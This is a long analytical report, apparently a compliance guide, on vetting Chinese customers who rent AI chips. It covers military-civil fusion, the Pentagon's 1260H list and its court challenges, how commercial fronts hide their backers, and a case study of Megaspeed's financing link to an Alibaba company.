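The approvals may not be stable. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, which could affect the eight American firms on the list. Democrats take control of Congress in January, three months before G42's approval expires. Parties to a contract that relies on these chips should agree on what happens to the tenant's data and prepaid rent if BIS lets the approval expire.

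## Military-civil fusion and control without majority ownership

Most of China's leading AI companies are private, and Alibaba and Tencent would not count as state-owned under the usual ownership tests. American officials often treat them as state-linked anyway, because China has a policy of using civilian industry for military purposes and can steer companies in which it holds few shares or none. A provider has to judge how far this applies to each Chinese customer, usually from incomplete evidence.

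### What the policy asks of companies

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a main part of his defence policy. Officials have recently used the term less in public, but the policy's goals appear unchanged.

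The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 applies military-civil fusion to AI. It calls for regular contact between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, and for civilian AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment. The plan mostly gives tasks to ministries and local governments. It does not order any particular company to serve the army, and the state relies mainly on incentives to bring companies in.

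The most direct incentive is a contract. A company can bid on tenders that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes, though secret work requires a security clearance and weapons work requires a production licence. Registered suppliers can get subsidies. A first public contract can also lead to invitation-only contracts, which often pay better than civilian work.

Industrial zones work less directly. Local governments offer companies in designated fusion parks benefits such as cheap land, tax relief or shared laboratories. Some tenants make drones for the army, but others may have moved there for the low rent, so being in such a park is weak evidence of military work. The industry ministry also awards titles such as "Little Giant", for small specialised firms, and "Single Champion", for leaders in a narrow product. These titles can bring money and prestige. More than 10,000 companies are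 Little Giants.

### Who supplies the army

McFaul and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 reported no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value where stated | Average value |
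|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | Not given in total | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Private companies won more contracts than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies won far more money. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Private firms have therefore entered the army's AI purchasing without displacing the old suppliers, though McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the military-civil fusion policy caused the change.

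The figures cover only notices that the PLA publishes, and those that state a price total $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The study also classified companies by what they said about themselves, so some of the 243 almost certainly have state ties they did not mention.

More recent evidence also shows private firms supplying the PLA. Private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that PLA tenders are strikingly explicit about sensitive needs, probably because the PLA wants bids from commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* says private firms are becoming a real force in defence procurement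 after decades of talk, but bureaucracy, corruption and American sanctions still hamper them.

The most successful private supplier in the CSET study was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It was until 2021 a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List. According to reports that McFaul and colleagues cite, iFlytek then sold its shares, and the new owners were iFlytek executives. Someone checking iFlytek Digital's ownership today could find a private company with no listed corporate parent, but a search of army award notices for its Chinese name would show that it supplies the military.

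### How a state steers a company it does not own

Contracts are one of several means of influence, and they are the easiest for an outsider to trace.

| Means | Where an outsider can look | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | Register entries for shareholders and directors, subsidiary by subsidiary | The shareholders' agreement; what the state's director blocks |
| Party committee | Articles of association; company website; Party newspapers | What the committee discusses and whether managers follow it |
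| State guidance fund | Register entries and fund announcements | Promises the company made in return for the money |
| Procurement | Award notices; licences the company advertises | Classified and invitation-only contracts |
| National Intelligence Law | The text of the law | Individual requests |

A special management share, or "golden share", is a small stake with rights far beyond its size. In April 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main operating company in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. An ordinary ownership threshold would not catch a 1 percent stake, but the US Energy Department's battery rule also counts board seats, and one seat in three exceeds its 25 percent threshold. However, the stake is in a Chinese subsidiary, so a check on ByteDance's parent in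 the Cayman Islands would miss it. The state has taken golden shares mainly in companies that run news and video services, and they are better evidence of control over content than of military work.

**Party committees** are much more common. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three Party members work, and China's Company Law obliges companies to support its activities. By the Party's count, 73 percent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, its formal role is lighter and includes organising members and encouraging the company to obey the law. Almost every large company has a committee, so a verifier learns little from finding one. It is more useful to check whether the articles of association require the board to consult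 the committee.

Guidance funds combine government money with other capital to invest in industries that the state favours. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 of them in early 2020. They had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan but had raised less than half of it. A fund usually holds a minority stake through a partnership, which may itself have private investors. The verifier has to trace each layer to find the size of the state's stake.

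Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Huawei relied on an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law did not oblige it to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a company could refuse officials in practice. Clarke's argument is stronger, because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to contest such a request. But the law applies to every Chinese company, so it can't help a provider tell one Chinese customer from another.

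### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 is the main American attempt to name the companies that these ties bring close to the Chinese military. It requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a list every year until the end of 2030. A company qualifies if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports.
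- It operates directly or indirectly in the United States.
- It has a specified tie to a Chinese military, security or industrial body, or it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

The specified ties are ownership, control, acting as an agent and, since December 2024, affiliation, which the law defines as being "in close formal or informal association". The bodies include the PLA, the police, the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), SASAC (which holds central state companies) and SASTIND (which oversees science and technology in the arms industry). A company can count as a military-civil fusion contributor if it knowingly receives help through the state's military-industrial planning, is affiliated with MIIT, is located in a fusion zone or holds a military production licence.

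On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon released an updated 1260H list that added 65 companies and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The new names included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The total rose from about 130 to 188. An earlier law had produced only 20 names a few years before, according to O'Keeffe's *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist* (2026).

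The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a brief reason for each company's designation. Some of these reasons are much easier to check than others.

| Company | Ground in the notice | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AVIC (aircraft) | SASAC directly owns and controls it | Yes, in the company register |
| Geosun | Received a military production licence | Possibly, if the company or a regulator announced it |
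| JA Solar | Titles of "Little Giant" and "Single Champion" | Yes, in official lists, but thousands of firms hold a title |
| BOE (displays) | Located in a fusion zone; affiliated with the PLA and MIIT | Only the address |
| Alibaba and Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC; affiliated with MIIT | No, the notice cites no facts |
| Tencent | "Indirectly affiliated with the PLA" | No, the notice cites no facts |

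A tie to MIIT can indicate a link to the military, because the ministry supervises the "Seven Sons", a group of defence universities. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, have sought to rent Nvidia chips. Northwestern Polytechnical also won 33 contracts in the CSET data, including one for an intelligent decision and control system. But MIIT also regulates telecoms and internet services, so any large Chinese internet company has dealings with it. The notice doesn't specify what kind of dealings Alibaba and Baidu had.

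Alibaba said it was not a military company or part of any fusion strategy, and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless" (WKYU, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*). In its lawsuit, Alibaba added that its board is independent and has no members with military affiliations, and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing (Daily Sabah, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*). The point about the board would rebut a claim of control, but the Pentagon did not make one. The point about products is only a partial answer, because an army can also use cloud services built for businesses.

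Politics affected the timing of the list. The Pentagon told Congress on 7 October 2025 that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). It posted a new list on 13 February 2026 and withdrew it about an hour later. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reported that a White House official had objected. Security officials did not want the Pentagon to drop the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The June list restored both companies and was otherwise almost identical to February's, according to DLA Piper (2026). A provider that relied on the published list would have learned of Alibaba's designation eight months after Congress did.

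The list also leaves out companies that do no business in the United States. According to WilmerHale, the Pentagon removed the 10 companies because it found that they did not operate there, so their removal is not evidence about their military ties. Of the three private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe as among the most successful, the June notice includes the drone maker JOUAV but not iFlytek Digital or the satellite-data company PIESAT.

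### What a listing prohibits

Section 1260H does not stop a cloud provider from renting chips to a listed company. Its restrictions mainly limit what the US government buys and whom it funds. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) predicts that this ban will have little immediate effect, given the kinds of companies on the list.

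A year later, from 30 June 2027, the ban will extend to listed companies' goods and services that reach the Pentagon through other suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best Value Awards* (2026) describes it as covering "certain products". A cloud provider with Pentagon contracts should therefore check its own purchases. Innolight, one of the companies added in June, makes optical components of the kind data centers use to connect servers, and the provider will need legal advice on whether the ban covers parts built into other products.

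The law also bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company whose lobbyists represent a listed firm. This rule had the quickest effect, because lobbying firms dropped their listed Chinese clients to keep their American defence clients.

A customer's listing affects its provider mainly indirectly. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that dealing with listed companies can raise risks under the export rules on military end users, and that a listing makes the Treasury more likely to restrict American investment in the company. The provider should ask a listed customer about its military clients and send it no controlled software or hardware until the customer answers.

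### How the listings fared in court

| Company | Ruling in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WuXi AppTec (drug research) | District court in Washington, 7 August | Pentagon may not enforce the listing while the case continues |
| DJI (drones) | Appeals court in Washington, 14 August | Pentagon won on most points; one issue goes back to the lower court |
| Hesai (laser sensors) | Appeals court in Washington, 18 August | Pentagon must give notice and a chance to reply before it lists |
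| Alibaba | District court in California, 26 October | Lobbying restriction blocked; Alibaba stays on the list |

*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, is the most useful of these cases for verifiers because the judge checked the Pentagon's sources. The Pentagon had found that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi through a fund of the aircraft maker AVIC, and said the fund held 5.32 percent of the company. But according to the web pages it cited, WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. By WuXi's calculation, the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or about 0.001 percent of the company, while a 5.32 percent stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

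The other two grounds, indirect affiliation with SASTIND and with the PLA, rested on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. According to the Pentagon's report, WuXi had won approval for studies with universities under SASTIND and with a PLA hospital. But the table listed drug companies such as Novo Nordisk as the applicants, and WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory. The judge pointed out that the table also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital of one of those universities, so the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

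The ruling does not show that WuXi has no military ties. The judge left open whether laboratory work for such studies could amount to a close association and faulted the Pentagon for misdescribing the work. A verifier who finds a state fund among a customer's investors should likewise check which company a percentage refers to, since this is easy to get wrong when reading a fund's report in translation.

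DJI fared worse in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, where Judge Garcia (2026) accepted that the company received state assistance. A Chinese planning agency had recognised it as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that come with the status. The appeals court required only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the finding, so its decision supports the finding less strongly than it may seem to. But the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the court sent that issue back.

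In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, the same judge held that a listing harms a company's reputation and excludes it from government contracts, so the Constitution entitles the company to see the unclassified evidence and reply before it is listed (Garcia, 2026). The ruling concerned a 2024 listing, but the court noted that the Pentagon might have repeated the error in June 2026, so other companies on the June list may have the same complaint. If the Pentagon complies, future listings should rest on better-tested evidence, but companies will also learn of a coming listing before their suppliers do.

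Alibaba won a narrow injunction that lets it share lobbyists with defence contractors, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* reports that the court refused to remove Alibaba from the Pentagon's blacklist before examining the Pentagon's evidence, and that two BYD subsidiaries sued over the lobbying restriction in September.

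### Is every large Chinese company an arm of the state?

If the Pentagon can call a carmaker a military company because of its ties to an industry ministry, a provider might conclude that sorting Chinese customers is pointless. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The Chinese state has a channel into every large company, whether a Party committee, a regulator, a fund or a contract.
2. No company can refuse a serious demand that comes through such a channel.
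3. A company that cannot refuse the state is, for a foreign supplier's purposes, part of the state.

The best-known scholarly support comes from *Beyond Ownership* (2015), in which the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that China's large private and state-owned companies have similar market access, subsidies, closeness to officials and roles in carrying out policy. They found that at 95 of the 100 largest private firms, the founder or controlling owner was serving or had served in a Party or state body, such as a people's congress. They concluded that the state controls private companies more than its shareholdings suggest.

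Their evidence supports the first premise, but they also argue that the state has less control over its own companies than ownership implies, and that successful firms, both state-owned and private, get much of what they want from officials. A founder with a seat in a people's congress can use it to lobby the state, and the state can use it to influence the founder, so the seat is evidence of a close relationship but not of who directs whom.

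The second premise holds for anything the leadership cares about. In November 2020 regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Companies resist on lesser matters. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had declined to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. A request from the army for a trained AI model would probably be closer to the Ant case, so a provider should accept this premise for military purposes.

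The third premise is the weak one, because it confuses what a state could order with what it has ordered. American courts can make American cloud companies hand over data they store abroad, yet few people would call Microsoft a government agency for that reason. A Chinese company, unlike Microsoft, can't fight such an order before an independent judge, which is a large difference. Even so, the Chinese state's power over Alibaba does not show that Alibaba is now using its rented chips for the army. Contracts, licences and the list of people who log in are evidence of how the chips are used.

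A category that includes every company also wastes the verifier's time. Suppose a provider has 400 Chinese customers, 20 of which supply the army, and 200 hours a year for detailed checks. If it checks all 400 equally, each gets half an hour, and the 20 suppliers get ten hours in total. If it first searches award notices and licences to narrow the field to 50 customers, including 16 of the suppliers, each gets four hours, and the 16 suppliers get 64 hours in total. The other four suppliers get no detailed check, but half an hour each would probably not have exposed them either.

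Broad categories also invite ridicule, which weakens the accurate listings. John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for Tencent, said that by the Pentagon's logic Ford and General Motors would be American military companies, Mint reports. DJI told the court that the Chinese units of Volkswagen and Nissan hold the same technology-center status that counted against DJI, but the judge found no evidence of this in the record. Sam Bresnick, a co-author of the CSET study, explained the appeal of broad measures in remarks that CSET reproduced: "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

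Defenders of the broad view can answer that the state keeps its directions secret, so finding none proves little. This argument is strong for very large training runs. Since the army already takes finished models from commercial laboratories, a provider should assume that the Chinese state could obtain any powerful model that a Chinese customer trains. The remote access rule reflects this by counting all Chinese customers together. For small orders, the argument would cast suspicion on millions of companies, since the army could order a single server's worth of computing through any of them. For these orders, a provider does better to focus on companies with a record of military work.

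### Tencent and the Osaka data center

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025 and is seeking removal, according to Fortune (2026). Tencent called the listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier.

| Evidence | Finding for Tencent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company, with a little under a quarter | Not state-owned |
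| Golden share | A state-backed fund reportedly took 1 percent of a media subsidiary in 2023 | Some influence over content |
| Party ties | Has a Party committee; its founder, Pony Ma, sat in the national legislature for ten years | Close to officials, like most of its peers |
| Pentagon list | Indirect affiliation with the PLA, with no facts given | A lead to check |
| Headquarters | Shenzhen | Its use counts under section 744.24 |

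The Pentagon's public case against Tencent is weaker than its case against Alibaba because it relies only on "indirect" affiliation and does not call Tencent a military-civil fusion contributor. The judge in the WuXi case doubted that the law covers indirect affiliation, because "directly or indirectly" seems to apply only to ownership and control. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it has not published. A verifier could not conclude from the public evidence that Tencent works for the army, but could not rule it out either, because the army also buys through resellers.

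In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Nvidia chips that it could not legally import into China. The chips were in a data center near Osaka run by Datasection, a Japanese marketing-data company that had become a neocloud. The site held about 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, most of them for Tencent, which had contracted through an intermediary. The industry understood the rules at the time to allow such rentals.

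At 36,000 TPP each, 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold in the remote access rule. If the arrangement still stands, the operator needs a licence to continue it after 17 February 2027. Tencent would also be the site's primary user on BIS's reading of section 744.23. Both results depend on where Tencent is headquartered, so they would be the same if the Pentagon had never listed the company or if Tencent proved that it had no contact with the army.

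Any military ties Tencent may have would matter when BIS reviews the licence application. The application should identify which Tencent units use the chips, what they train and whether any model goes to the armed forces or the police. Tencent's advertising and video feeds might not need a licence under the exception for recommender systems, but its Hunyuan language model would need one. The operator could not answer any of these questions if its records listed only the intermediary.

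## Finding the state behind a commercial front

Tencent got its chips in Osaka through an intermediary. An ordinary intermediary may well answer honestly when a provider asks whom it is buying for, but a commercial front is set up to hide the state body or listed firm it acts for, so its own declarations are of little use to a verifier. Records of its dealings are more useful, because even a front has to register, borrow, pay and take delivery, and it can't control what others write down about it.

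### Five ways to hide a link

A state body that expects a refusal can set up a new company with no known ties to the state. The company register usually lists the founding date, directors and address, which the verifier can compare with the order. A four-month-old firm with one director does not normally rent 1,000 H100s unless somebody else is paying.

A customer can use an alias without setting up a second company. It orders in the name of a laboratory or design centre, and the same people as before receive the log-ins. The verifier may not find that name in any register, which is a warning sign. The delivery address, the staff's email accounts and the networks they log in from can also link the alias to the customer.

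An intermediary buyer is a separate firm that signs the contract and passes on what it receives. In 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS added to its Entity List several companies it described as fronts or purchasing agents for a Pakistani firm, Advanced Engineering Research Organization. That firm had been on the list since 2014 and had bought American goods for the Air Weapons Complex, a government agency that oversees cruise missiles and drones. An American exporter selling to one of these intermediaries therefore had two companies between itself and the Pakistani state.

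Public tenders are the best place to find an intermediary, because the buyer often has to name the winning supplier. In the Reuters review of Chinese tenders, all four buyers that named AWS went through intermediaries. A provider can search award notices for its own product names and compare the winners, dates and sums with its new accounts. If a small trading company wins a tender to supply an AWS account for 200,000 yuan and opens one the next week, the buyer in the notice is probably the real user.

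A nominee owner holds shares on behalf of someone else. American prosecutors accused the Chinese telecom company Huawei of using this method with Skycom, a Hong Kong firm that did business in Iran. According to the indictment, Huawei told banks that it had sold Skycom to an unrelated buyer in 2007, but it controlled the buyer. In November 2026 a jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating Iran sanctions and lying to banks, among other charges, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). Reuters had found a link in Hong Kong company records in 2013, reporting that Huawei's finance chief had sat on Skycom's board after the supposed sale. Huawei was hiding its own business, but a ministry could use the same arrangement.

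A backer can also gain much of an owner's influence without holding shares, by lending the front money for chips, leasing chips to it, guaranteeing its debts or prepaying for years of computing time. No test that adds up shares will detect this. Secured loans leave a useful record, however. In Malaysia, Singapore and Britain, a lender that takes equipment as security risks losing that security in a bankruptcy unless someone registers it, usually within weeks. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to get this record right, whereas a false statement about who owns a company seldom costs anyone money.

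Each of these traces also has an innocent explanation.

| Method | Where the trace is | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New shell company | Founding date, former names, shared addresses and directors | Start-ups are new and often use their company secretary's address |
| Alias | Address, email accounts, log-ins; no entry in the register | University institutes often order in their own name |
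| Intermediary buyer | Award notices; payments soon after a state buyer pays | Resellers openly do this every day |
| Nominee owner | Directors or bank signatories who work for someone else | Foreign firms hire local directors to meet residence rules |
| Financing in place of shares | Registers of charges, lease records, guarantees in accounts | Many data centers borrow against their chips |

### Megaspeed's first two years

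Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS listed in November 2026, left several of these traces. The company denies wrongdoing, and US authorities had announced no charges against it by late November.

Megaspeed International was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese games group. It was renamed in March 2023, the same month Alice Huang became managing director. She left the board that November. Around then, Megaspeed got a new parent, Swiftdata. Swiftdata was founded in October 2023 and owns all of Megaspeed, according to the Reuters report on company filings in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

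Swiftdata's sole director, Tan Yong Pong, joined Megaspeed's board on the day Huang left it. Reuters spells his name Tan Yong Peng, so a verifier should search for both spellings.

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet its 2024 cash flow statement listed only $844,555 under investing activities. Unless the company recorded its purchases under another heading, it probably relied on credit, leases or customers' money to add those assets. The next step is to find out who provided the funding.

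Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported by November 2025, and called Megaspeed the biggest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times.

In early 2024, a careful landlord could have learned from the Singapore register that this customer had recently left a Chinese group, changed its name, come under a parent company only months old and replaced its managing director with one new director. These changes are legal and quite common, but they also fit the "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" that BIS later told suppliers to look behind.

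### The pledge to Apex

On 18 June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computing and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Apex could claim these assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to Malaysian records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

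The Singapore register was enough to trace Apex to Alibaba. Apex's records name a Cayman Islands company as its immediate parent and Alibaba Group Holding as its ultimate one. Apex's address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease, and one of Apex's directors has also been a director of Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company since 2016. The newspaper found that a former Apex director had the same name as an Alibaba Cloud executive but could not confirm that they were the same person.

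Culper Research, an American firm that had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba might have put billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The pledge is consistent with that allegation, but it is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, since a customer that prepays for computing power may demand the equipment as security. The Financial Times reported in November that Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's major customers. Neither company answered The Straits Times' questions about their relationship.

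Whichever story is right, a company headquartered in China had a claim on AI equipment in Malaysia, which gave a chip seller reason to ask who was using it. The New York Times counted more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, beginning in June 2024, the month of the pledge, and running to June 2025. The technology could not go to China. Malaysian companies have 30 days to register such a claim, so a seller who searched the register in August 2024 would probably have found Apex before most of the shipments arrived.

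The answer also matters under section 744.23 as BIS now reads it. The pledge does not show whether Alibaba bought the hardware indirectly or rented more than half of the data center.

### What the inspections could find

US investigators opened their inquiry in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the Department of Justice (2026) describes as chief executive at the time. According to the register, she had left the board 19 months earlier. Megaspeed says that she left the company on 30 August 2025 and has not explained her role in between. A verifier who relied on the register would have recorded Tan as the person in charge. A verifier does better to also ask who negotiates, approves payments and gives technical orders, and to compare those names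 with the register.

In December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" in the previous six months and had found no evidence of illegal chip transfers. The American account of the inquiry confirms the June inspection but does not give its result. The Business Times asked the Malaysian ministry whether it had carried out the checks, but had received no reply by publication (*No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*, 2026).

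Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that the country had not opened an investigation and had been shown no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Later that week, his ministry said it was looking into whether chips had been re-exported from Malaysia. Around the same time, Singapore confirmed that it was investigating possible false declarations about servers that had gone to Malaysia and might have been sent on from there, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

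Even if Megaspeed did pass every inspection, each inspector sees the racks on only one day, and a dishonest operator can prepare for it. In a separate case, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun had helped set up dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to check on machines that were already in China. Inspectors can make such deception harder by reading serial numbers, switching machines on and arriving unannounced.

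Even a perfect count of the servers would not identify their users. If all of Speedmatrix's servers had been running in Malaysia, Alibaba could still have rented every one of them from Hangzhou. An inspection tests for smuggling, but testing for remote use means checking contracts, payments and log-ins. Megaspeed's statement addresses only smuggling.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards and asked whether the block had covered its subsidiaries. Shipping records show an Nvidia circuit board for high-performance processors going from Megaspeed to Speedmatrix as late as 18 November 2025. The board may have come from stock Megaspeed already held, so the shipment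 does not prove that Nvidia's block failed. Still, a supplier that blocks a parent company should block its subsidiaries by name on the same day.

### The listing and the landlords

On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed's Thai company. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing products, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the rule does not state that any diversion took place and does not name Apex's parent.

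Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and said Apex had never diverted chips covered by US export restrictions. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its processors and review its compliance.

The names in the listing could confuse a screener. "PT" marks an Indonesian company, but BIS lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, where Megaspeed's accounts show a subsidiary called Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd. A provider should treat both names as matches until BIS clarifies the entry. The accounts also show subsidiaries in Australia and the United States, which BIS did not list. The Affiliates Rule would cover the Australian one, but the rule is suspended.

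DayOne Data Centers, a Singapore operator, had leased 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix. The day after the listing, it began telling lenders that it was ending the contract, according to the Bloomberg report in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). If the figure excludes cooling, 18 megawatts would power about 14,400 H100s, or 19 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

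Nine months earlier, in February 2026, the data centre operator Bridge Data Centres had told its lenders that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts once meant for Megaspeed to the cloud provider Zenlayer. It may have had purely commercial reasons.

The seller of a building plot also saw a warning sign. MSFusion, which was dormant at the end of 2024, had agreed by August 2025 to buy land in Johor for 263.2 million ringgit (about $65 million). On 27 August 2026 the seller announced that it had sent MSFusion a default notice over 225.9 million ringgit, and on 9 September that its lawyers had received the full balance. It did not say where the money came from. A bank would normally ask about the source of such a payment, and a landlord or cloud provider receiving one should too.

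### Which check would have worked, and when

| Check | Earliest useful date | What it would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Former names, Singapore register | March 2023 | A Chinese games group as the former parent |
| Directors and owner, Singapore register | November 2023 | A new parent and a single new director |
| Register of charges, Malaysia | About July 2024 | An Alibaba company's claim on Speedmatrix's equipment |
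| Annual accounts | 2025, when the 2024 figures were available | $3 billion in assets and almost no cash invested |
| Asking whether any supplier had refused to sell | June 2025 | Nvidia's block, if Megaspeed answered truthfully |
| Visit to Megaspeed's registered office | October 2025 or earlier | An office with no sign of activity |
| Visit to Swiftdata's registered address | November 2026 or earlier | An interior design firm that denied knowing Swiftdata |
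| Screening names against the Entity List | 23 November 2026 | The listing |

Name screening, which most providers automate, would have been the last check to work, 29 months after the pledge. Searching the charges register would have been the most valuable check, because that register lists a backer that Megaspeed's share register does not. This search would cost little to add to the standard checks for any customer that wants hundreds of chips.

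None of the early findings proves diversion. A provider that had found them in 2024 would have had grounds to ask Megaspeed for its financing contracts and a list of its largest users, but not to accuse the company of anything.

### What the case shows about the Chinese state

The Megaspeed case is good evidence that a private Chinese company can have a strong interest in chips held by a firm in which it owns no shares. It does little to show that the state was a hidden customer, because Alibaba is private and the Pentagon cited no facts when it put Alibaba on the Section 1260H list. Calling Apex a state front on that basis would repeat the mistake of treating every large Chinese company as an arm of the government.

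Public records show state money behind companies connected to Megaspeed, but show none in Megaspeed itself. Reuters found that companies connected to Alice Huang's family and associates had listed up to 764 AI servers and modules, valued at $270 million, in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment used to raise finance. An arm of AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, had financed 128 of the servers, worth $57 million, and leased them to Century Litong, a Shanghai cloud company. A state-backed Shanghai fund had also once held shares in Century Litong's former parent. The details are in The Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* (2026).

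The AVIC lease shows that state money paid for the servers, but it shows little about who directs Century Litong, because leasing firms that belong to state groups finance equipment across Chinese industry. Century Litong is connected to Megaspeed through family ties and former shareholdings, and Reuters reported no loan or stake between them. The records do not establish that the servers held prohibited chips or how the servers entered China.

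A verifier can still sometimes work out the type of chip from a loan record that doesn't name it. One entry in the registry describes 1,024 processors with a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs". If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, each processor performs about 966 trillion operations a second, which is close to the H100 and to the H800, a version Nvidia made for China, and far above the A100's 312 trillion. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so the figure alone does not show that export rules were broken.

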